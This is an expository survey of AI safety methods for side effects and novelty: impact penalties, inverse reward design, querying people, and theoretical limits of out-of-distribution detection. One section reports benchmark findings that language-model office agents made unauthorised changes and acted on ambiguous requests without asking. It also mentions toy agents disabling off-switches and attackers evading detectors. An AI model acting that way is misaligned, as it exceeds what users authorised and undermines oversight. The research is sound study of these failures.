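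SODA-MPC's fallback relies on less knowledge than its ordinary controller, because it needs only the pedestrian's top speed and not a prediction of their path. But someone on a Onewheel can move faster than the assumed limit of 4.5 metres per second, so the reachable set, which should cover everywhere the pedestrian could get to, would be too small. A designer could raise the limit, but even at 4.5 metres per second, a pedestrian in the middle of the 7.2-metre-wide simulated road could reach either edge in 0.8 seconds. With a much higher limit, the car might hardly ever find a way past.

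The fallback also has to be available when the alarm goes off. SODA-MPC's ordinary controller plans only around the pedestrian's predicted path, and it may bring the car so close to the pedestrian that no plan can avoid the whole reachable set. A designer could require every ordinary plan to leave room for the fallback, but the car would then drive more cautiously all the time.

The hardest case is a change in the effects of the agent's own actions. SODA-MPC assumes an exact model of how the car responds to steering and braking. If ice changes that response, a detector based on prediction error may raise an alarm. But the fallback relies on the same brakes and the same wrong model, so the alarm is also evidence that the fallback may not work.

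The Oregon team ended its 2017 slides, published by the Future of Life Institute, by asking which safety action a system should take after an alarm and how anyone could prove that the combined system is safe. SODA-MPC offers an answer for one kind of surprise, a pedestrian who moves strangely but no faster than expected. A system facing a surprise that no designer had prepared for would have to invent a response. In his talk *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021), Dietterich graded AI systems on the habits of organisations that rarely fail. He gave them an A for keeping track of a situation, a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions.

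## Effects of actions that the model does not mention

An agent can also do harm when everything around it is familiar. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers where the box is and how long each push takes, but not dirt. The shortest route crosses a rug, so the robot pushes the box over it and dirties the rug.

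An anomaly detector would not stop the robot, because the room looks ordinary before it acts. A detector based on prediction error would not help either, because the box moves exactly as the model predicts. Even afterwards, the robot's readings are the same as in a harmless run. The car whose approach makes pedestrians jump out of the way has the same problem.

The dirt may be missing from the robot's reward or from its state. If the robot's camera detects whether the rug is clean but the reward depends only on time, the robot has the information but no incentive to use it. If the robot has no such camera, the problem is much harder to fix, because a clean rug and a dirty one are the same state to the robot and no rule based on its states can distinguish them.

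### Recording more variables

The Oregon team's 2015 abstract, published by the Future of Life Institute, recommends recording as many variables as possible, which would leave fewer out of the model's state. But adding variables can greatly increase the data needed. A full table of one action's effects covers 1,024 starting states if the world has 10 yes-or-no variables, and more than a million if it has 20. Dietterich suggests using causal models, which represent what an intervention changes and tend to be more compact. If each of the 20 variables depends on only three others, the model needs 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities for each action, although the system still has to learn which three each variable depends on.

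Monitoring more variables also causes more false alarms, just as irrelevant features do in any anomaly detector. A system that monitors 1,000 independent variables, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm at each step. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a rate of about 0.001 percent for each variable. A conformal test needs at least about 100,000 calibration examples to raise an alarm at that level, and it would miss all but the most extreme changes. Real variables are often correlated, which makes the chance of at least one false alarm somewhat lower.

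An alarm for unusual values may also miss the side effect. If the robot dirtied the rug on every training run, a dirty rug is a normal reading. To discover the side effect, the system would have to compare what happens when the robot pushes the box with what happens when it doesn't. That comparison could show that the robot causes the dirt, but it wouldn't show whether anyone minds.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

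A designer who tests a robot only on grass and dirt has no reason to mention lava. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training map:

P(written reward | intended weights w) ∝ exp(κ w·f).

Here w gives the intended value of each kind of terrain, f counts how much of each kind the robot crosses on the training map when it follows the written reward, and κ measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w.

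No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava weight always multiplies zero. The written reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before. As an invented example, suppose the robot is sure that each dirt cell has a reward of −1, and thinks that −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely rewards for a lava cell. On a new map, it can take a short route through three dirt cells and one lava cell, or a long route through seven dirt cells.

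| Value of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −7 |
| +10 | +7 | −7 |
| Average | −3 | −7 |
| Worst case | −13 | −7 |

If the written reward gives lava a value of 0, a robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava, and so does one that averages over its uncertainty. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the probabilities to plan this way, but they acknowledge that the same robot would also avoid a pot of gold that its designer forgot to mention.

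Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome is assigned zero reward, because the possible reward functions have no common reference point. In a preliminary comparison, setting zero at the average mix of terrain the robot would cross in training worked best. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes three alternative ways to plan cautiously: using the worst case for each state, using the worst case for a whole route, and comparing with baseline features.

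Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it avoided lava reliably. In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 sensor readings that varied with the terrain. The designer's reward came from a linear formula fitted to readings from grass, dirt and the target. The robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual readings fitted the training behaviour as well as rewards that did not.

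Every method performed worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels and sometimes labeled it "target", so its output lacked the information that the robot needed.

The method therefore requires features that distinguish lava from familiar terrain, and a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the intended reward. Within those limits, it can prevent harm that the model has no variable for. If the training map had no rugs, the robot would avoid rugs even without a variable for dirt, but only because rugs are new to it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) object that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct in the training environment. If the training route crossed a rug, the robot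 would treat that as evidence that crossing rugs is fine.

### Penalising impact

Krakovna and colleagues propose charging an agent for changing the world, whether or not the change is new. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus λd, where λ is the weight of the penalty and d measures how far the current state is from a *baseline* state. In their measure, *relative reachability*, d is the average loss of access to other states:

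d = (1/N) Σₛ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

N is the number of states, and R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Another version gives partial credit to states that take longer to reach.

In one of their test worlds, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and each move costs 1 point. Pushing the box down is quicker but traps it in a corner for good. Pushing it to the right takes longer but leaves it movable. Suppose the routes take 5 and 7 moves, and that of 100 states, the first push puts 60 out of reach and the second puts 10 out of reach. With λ = 30 and a single charge for each push, the totals are:

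| Push | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Into the corner | 50 − 5 = 45 | 45 − 30 × 0.6 = 27 |
| To the right | 50 − 7 = 43 | 43 − 30 × 0.1 = 40 |

The penalty makes the agent choose the longer route. A simpler penalty, which only checks whether the agent can restore the starting state, would fail here because an agent that pushes the box right and then back ends up on the other side of it, so both pushes get the maximum penalty. In the experiments, this penalty failed with every baseline, while relative reachability came close to the best possible score.

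The choice of baseline can create new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is instead the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own work. In a test that rewarded saving a vase from falling off a belt, some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken without them.

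Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, an idea they take from Turner and colleagues at Oregon State and Berkeley. The agent must also simulate the steps that follow to account for delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty for an action is the total change, up or down, in the agent's ability to pursue each goal, compared with doing nothing. The goals need not resemble anything the designer wants, and five randomly generated ones were enough in the paper's tests.

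The experiments used five small worlds, in which the agent should not trap a box, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or block a pallet on its way to someone. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
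| Attainable utility, full version | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, no simulation of later steps | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, penalty for losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The full version simulated later steps with a perfect model, which a real robot would not have. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

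*SafeLife* is a harder test, with randomly generated levels in which patterns of cells grow and change. The agent gets points for creating or removing certain patterns and should leave the others alone. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) calls avoiding side effects a large and unsolved problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), attainable utility preservation caused 27.8 percent of the side effects of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on an easy building task, and earned more reward. It caused three quarters of PPO's side effects on an easy removal task and 63 percent on a harder task, where it also earned less reward than PPO. A naive penalty on changes to the level caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation on two of these tasks, but the agent earned less reward.

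Neither penalty measures effects that the agent's variables don't record. If a clean rug and a dirty rug are the same state, pushing the box over the rug makes no state unreachable and affects no goal defined on those states. The random goals in the experiments did not have to refer specifically to the box or the person, but they were functions of states that recorded both. An action that causes unrecorded harm can raise the penalty only if it also changes something the agent records.

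### Objections to impact penalties

Doing nothing can be a harmful baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car that will crash if it stops steering on a winding road. If a penalty compares the car's actions with that crash, it won't count coffee spilled inside the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that one is hard to define for every task.

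Penalties can also discourage useful changes. Attainable utility preservation would penalize an agent for making a factory better at producing everything, because it counts increases in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. Turner and colleagues defend counting increases because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. The designer can still allow a change by making the task reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to break eggs for an omelette but not to break a vase to save a few steps, and a suitable λ can allow the first and discourage the second.

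Choosing λ is a separate problem. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead raise or lower λ after each observed result, as in adaptive conformal inference. Their method works only if someone notices the harm.

A harder objection is that an agent is not penalized for failing to prevent harm. If a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, doing nothing has zero penalty. The reply is that the task reward should cover preventing such harm, since an agent that tried to stop every change would also take people's sushi off the belt before they could eat it. This is reasonable, but it means that a penalty on impact is not enough to determine which changes the agent should prevent. The vase and the sushi move along the belt in the same way, and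 only a person's preferences make one outcome bad and the other good.

### Asking people which effects matter

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks before changing anything it is not sure it may change. The agent classes each feature of the world as free to change, locked or unknown, and treats unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise.

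In their example, a robot must turn off a switch in another part of a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and moving one of two boxes would shorten them. The robot first works out which unknown features could affect its choice. It never asks about a third box or another door, because no useful route changes them.

If the robot can ask only a few questions, it chooses those with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose a safe route takes 30 steps, the carpet route takes 10, and the door route takes 20 without moving a box. If the robot asks only about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free, so it walks 30 steps instead of 20, a regret of 10. If it asks only about the door, it might walk 30 steps when it could have crossed the carpet in 10, a regret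 of 20. It should therefore ask about the carpet. Asking only about a box has no value, because the robot would still need permission to open the door.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulations on a grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm took less time than an exhaustive search and found equally good questions. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, presents a method for finding a safe plan, or proving that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

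However, the method assumes that the agent has a complete model of the world and lacks only knowledge of the person's preferences. If the model has no variable for dirt on the carpet, the robot cannot ask whether it may dirty the carpet. It might ask whether it may move the box and get permission from someone who isn't thinking about the carpet.

Saisubramanian and colleagues let people report harm after it occurs. In one version, a person gives penalties for some of the robot's actions, and the robot trains a model to predict penalties for the rest. The robot can take a set amount of extra time beyond the fastest route, called the *slack*, and it chooses the route with the lowest predicted penalty within that limit. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the fastest route that avoids the rug takes 26, the robot needs 6 minutes of slack to avoid the rug entirely. With 4 minutes of slack,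 it chooses the route with the lowest predicted penalty among those that take 24 minutes or less.

They compared several kinds of feedback on simulated maps:

- **Exact penalties or strict approval** for randomly chosen actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 examples.
- **Lenient approval**, in which the person objected only to severe harm, left the robot unaware of mild harm.
- **Corrections** needed few examples, because the person stopped the robot and named a better action, but someone had to watch it constantly.
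- **Demonstrations** did not always help, since they gave no information about places the person never went.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also has the agent choose the kind of feedback that should be most informative.

The robot can learn these penalties without a variable for dirt, so this approach can account for an effect outside its model. It does need variables for the causes of the dirt. In the box-pushing test, the robot predicted penalties from whether it was pushing the box and what surface it was on. Without the surface variable, it couldn't tell pushes on rugs from pushes on bare floor. If a third of pushes were on rugs with a penalty of 10 each, and the rest had no penalty, the robot would predict about 3.3 for every push and have no reason to avoid rugs.

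Someone also has to see the harm and connect it to the action. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit this version to effects that appear immediately, always follow from the same action in the same state, and are not catastrophic. The last limit matters because a penalty learned from a fatal accident cannot prevent that accident.

Their other proposal, *environment shaping*, leaves the robot's model unchanged. A person looks at examples of the robot's planned routes and rearranges the surroundings, for instance by rolling up the rug. This works even if the model has no variables for rugs or dirt, but the person must foresee the harm and be able to change the room.

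### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents that handle email and calendars can cause side effects while doing what a user asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared that list with what the agent did. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two emails with the same subject. In another, the agent should move one meeting without sending new invitations to outside partners.

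The agents completed 89.2 percent of tasks but made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects outside the organisation. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorised change, so a test that checked only the goal would have counted those runs as successes. The table gives percentages for six of the models, which newer ones have since replaced.

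| Model | Goal achieved | Unauthorised change | Acted on an ambiguous request without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 20.0 |

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved almost the same share of goals, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often. Ambiguous requests led to many of the unauthorised changes, although the instructions told every model to ask when a request was unclear. When the ambiguous tasks are excluded, 4.1 percent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The definition of "unauthorised" is strict and people may disagree with it, but in an audit of 78 changes on which most human judges agreed, their judgement matched the program's classification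 on 72.

A policy requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. Slack in the box-pushing problem involves the same trade-off.

These agents could see the relevant emails, meetings and tickets, so the gap was mostly in the instruction. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes an instruction as an imperfect proxy for what the user wants, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a written reward. Its method makes small, realistic changes to harmless computer tasks until an agent does something unsafe. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on harms they can recognize only by combining two harmless-looking facts, in areas such as allergies and drug interactions. It reports that agents cause such harms even when they know about them.

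Sometimes the agent can't see the effect of its action. If it sends a payment request and gets no reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Li's finding that leading agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 percent of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. *Idempotency keys*, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it, reduced such repeats from 28 to 4 percent. The keys, like rolling up the rug, protect against the side effect without adding anything to the agent's model.

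## What no detector can guarantee

A robot with no variable for dirt cannot learn from its own records to keep a rug clean. A short proof shows that detectors of unfamiliar inputs have similar limits. A detector with a low false-alarm rate must accept a large set of inputs. If that set contains every member of a novel class, the detector will never detect that class.

A rule that flags 5 percent of photographs of familiar insects will never flag an undescribed mayfly whose photographs all resemble the other 95 percent. Making the rule random does not help. If it flags familiar inputs with an average probability of 5 percent, it flags some of them with a probability of 5 percent or less, and it will miss a novel class made up of those inputs at least 95 percent of the time.

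The argument applies to each rule separately. Another rule might flag this mayfly, but it would accept a different set of inputs and so miss a different class.

### A blind spot for every score

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that even a score based on exact knowledge of the familiar distribution does no better than guessing against some novel distributions, whatever the threshold.

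The proof relies on the fact that a score reduces each input to one number, so many different inputs usually share a score. A novel distribution can therefore have the same proportion of inputs at each score as the familiar one, but with different inputs at those scores. The detector then flags the same share of novel and familiar inputs at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose a detector uses two measurements of each insect, scaled so that familiar values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density then depends only on distance from the centre, so (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) get the same density score. Suppose also that a novel species always has two equal measurements but lies at the same range of distances from the centre as familiar insects. The species forms an obvious straight line on a plot, but the density score can't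 detect it.

A score based on the difference between the measurements would catch this species every time. But it would miss a species whose measurements are both 10 units larger than a familiar insect's, and the density score would catch that species easily. Using both scores would catch both species, but the combined alarm is still a single rule that can miss other species. A hundred specimens whose measurements fall on a straight line would also look suspicious as a group, but an alarm usually has to work from one specimen at a time.

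Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers must specify which novelties matter. They studied *deep generative models*, networks that learn the distribution of their training images. Some of these models, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, had given higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. They argue that small estimation errors are the likely cause. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 novel ones, and a model wrongly gives 1 percent of the total probability to the novel images, spread evenly. Each novel image gets a probability of one in a million, and each familiar image gets slightly less. Every novel image now ranks above every familiar one, although the model would generate a novel image only once in 100 attempts on average.

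A designer who has examples of the novelty can fix such errors. One network trained on pictures of clothing had an AUROC of 0.097 at detecting handwritten digits. Training the same type of network to give digits a low probability raised the AUROC to 1.000 and hardly changed how well it modelled clothing.

### When familiar examples are enough

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extend a 2022 paper on when a program can learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. They call the problem *learnable* if one algorithm's average error approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. The same rate must hold for every combination of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

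If every combination is possible, the problem is not learnable. One reason is that familiar and new inputs can look alike. Suppose 20 percent of photographs of familiar species are badly blurred, and so is every photograph of a new species. If the new species makes up 1 percent of inputs, flagging blurred photographs as new misclassifies 19.8 percent of inputs, while accepting them as familiar misclassifies 1 percent. If it makes up half of inputs, flagging misclassifies 10 percent and accepting misclassifies 50 percent. The better choice depends on how common the new species is, but the training photographs include only familiar species and are the same in both cases.

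A detector can fail even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Suppose each insect specimen carries one of a million codes, with familiar insects using all but one of them equally often and a novel species always carrying the remaining one. After 1,000 familiar specimens, about 99.9 percent of the codes are still unseen, and any of them could belong to the novel species. A detector that accepts unseen codes will miss the novel species, and one that rejects them will flag about 99.9 percent of familiar insects. Several million examples would solve this problem, but if the number of codes has no limit, no fixed number of examples is enough for every case.

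Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard neural networks and non-overlapping classes, the problem is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but that is little reassurance, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the difficulty remains even when the learner may use any rule and the number of examples needed may vary between problems, so neural networks are not its cause. If the classes don't overlap and nothing else is assumed, no learner can guarantee an average error below π(1 − π), where π is the share of inputs that are novel. If 10 percent of inputs are novel, that limit is 9 percent, while a program that accepts every input has an error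 of 10 percent.

They also find assumptions that make detection possible. The last column of the table shows whether anyone can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

| Assumption | Rule that works | Known number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs are always more than a known distance from familiar ones | Accept only inputs within that distance of a training example | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
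| The classes do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes no faster than a known rate | Accept inputs very close to training examples, or where the estimated familiar density is high | Yes, under the same condition |
| The classes do not overlap, familiar data are spread continuously, and anything between two familiar inputs is also familiar | Accept everything that lies between training examples | No, with two or more features |

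The first rule never accepts a novel input, because every novel input is too far from every training example. Its only errors are false alarms on familiar inputs that are also too far from every training example. Suppose familiar insects vary by 10 mm in length and novel ones differ from all of them by more than 1 mm. The familiar range divides into ten 1 mm intervals, and one training example in an interval is enough for the rule to accept every length in it. About 370 examples then keep the average false-alarm rate below 1 percent. With ten such measurements, and distance defined as the largest difference in any one of them, the familiar range divides into 10 billion cells. The same calculation requires about 370 billion examples, although real insects would occupy far fewer cells.

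The third assumption fits raw images poorly, because the midpoint between two photographs of stoneflies is a double exposure. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether novel classes that closely resemble known ones can be detected. They advise against expecting any algorithm to work everywhere.

### Coverage for every individual input

Prediction sets have a similar limit. Conformal coverage is an average over inputs, but a user may want 90 percent coverage for each photograph separately. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can guarantee this for every distribution and still give useful sets. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof.

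Suppose one exact photograph, x, has zero probability of appearing in the training data. We can compare our world with a second one that is the same except that the label of x is drawn at random from the 54 insect groups. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the method must return the same sets for x. In the second world, the sets can contain the random label 90 percent of the time only if they hold at least 0.9 × 54 = 48.6 labels on average. The sets for x must therefore be just as large in our world, even if x is a perfectly clear picture of a common stonefly.

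A program could do equally well by ignoring the photograph and returning all 54 labels nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise. For numerical predictions with no upper limit, the average length of the interval is infinite. Digital photographs can repeat exactly, but if the probability of that is one in a billion and there are 10,000 training examples, the average number of labels falls by less than 0.001.

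One solution is to guarantee coverage for groups of inputs, such as each known class. Another is to assume a model, and Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ordinary linear regression. If the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normal noise with the same spread everywhere, the standard prediction interval has exact coverage at every input. But if the relationship stops being linear outside the range of the training data, the interval can fail for those unfamiliar inputs.

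The 2026 paper's main contribution is to derive such results from classical statistics. It treats a conformal predictor as a test of exchangeability. The predictor adds the new input, paired with a candidate label, to the data and keeps the label if the test does not reject exchangeability. Any method that guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data is therefore a conformal predictor with some score, so a designer can't escape the limits of conformal prediction by designing a new method with the same guarantee.

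The paper also shows that, for independent data, the score 1/P(y | x) gives the smallest prediction sets on average. This score does not depend on how unusual the photograph is, so it gives no protection against novel inputs.

### What the features leave out

A detector can use only the features that a system records. If a novel mayfly species produces the same features as a known one, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. The system could flag both. If the known species makes up 2 percent of familiar insects, flagging it adds at most 2 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate, but the survey loses every specimen of that species.

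A bound that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam covers partial overlap. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the familiar and novel distributions give to any set of feature values. Then

detection rate ≤ a + D,

where a is the false-alarm rate. The proof is short: the inputs that raise an alarm have a probability of at most a among familiar inputs, and the novel distribution can give them at most D more. If D = 0.6 and a = 0.05, no detector can catch more than 65 percent of the novel inputs.

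Real detectors often fall well short of what their features allow. When Li and colleagues used images from novel classes to choose which directions in a network's feature space to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of novel images made detection worse on others, so a designer who doesn't know what novelties to expect can't tell which directions to keep. Combining distance scores with class probabilities, which come from the same features, did not help consistently either.

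When a new kind of object looks like a familiar one in the recorded data, the remedy is to record a different kind of data. Someone on a Onewheel may look like a pedestrian in a single image, but a radar reading of their speed would distinguish them. Two mayflies that look identical in photographs may have different DNA. Training on more classes can also help, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

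### Adversaries who look for the gap

A detector misses ordinary novel inputs by chance, but an attacker can search for inputs it will miss. Suppose the missed-alarm guarantee of Liu and colleagues holds, and the detector misses 5 percent of novel inputs from the distribution it was set for. An attacker who tries 60 inputs drawn independently from that distribution has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one past the detector. The attacker can then submit copies of that input, and the detector will miss all of them. The 5 percent figure is still correct for the original distribution, but the attacker's inputs no longer come from it.

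An attacker who can see the anomaly scores can evade a detector more easily, because they can alter an input step by step and keep each change that lowers its score. Security researchers have repeatedly defeated published detectors with attacks designed for each one.

A guarantee on false alarms still holds under such attacks because it covers only familiar inputs, provided the attacker cannot tamper with the calibration data. To limit missed alarms, a designer can hide the scores and restrict the number of attempts, which makes attacks harder but not impossible. A guarantee for every input in a defined set is stronger than one for an average. For example, if SODA-MPC's car can avoid the pedestrian's whole reachable set, it will avoid a collision even if the pedestrian is trying to be hit, as long as the pedestrian moves no faster than assumed.

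### Novelties that actually occur

An engineer might reply that a detector needs to catch only the novelties that occur. A stream is unlikely to contain a species with measurements arranged to defeat one particular score. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and novel inputs.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the theorems that detection is hopeless, but it is a claim about a particular setting and needs evidence from that setting. Li and colleagues point out that the novelties in driving are different each time, so success on one collection may be weak evidence of success on the next.

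One useful test holds out the novelties that arrived most recently. For example, ecologists could build a detector using only the species recorded up to 2023, then test it on species that first appeared later. The number of new species matters more than the number of photographs, because a thousand pictures of one mayfly show only how the detector handles that mayfly. Even a detector that caught all of 20 new species might not be very reliable, since one that misses 14 percent of new species would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 20.

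Specialists could also examine a random sample of the objects that the detector accepted. Suppose it accepts 9,000 of 10,000 objects, and 80 of the 1,000 it flags are novel. If specialists check 300 accepted objects and find nothing novel, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 90 of the 9,000 are novel. But the detector may still have missed 90 of 170 novel objects, which is more than half. To show that it missed no more than about a tenth of the novel objects, they would need to check more than 2,500 accepted objects without finding a novel one.

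They would also have to repeat the check as the seasons and species changed. Engineers could audit recordings from cars in the same way, but the most dangerous unfamiliar events may be too rare to appear in any sample small enough for people to check.
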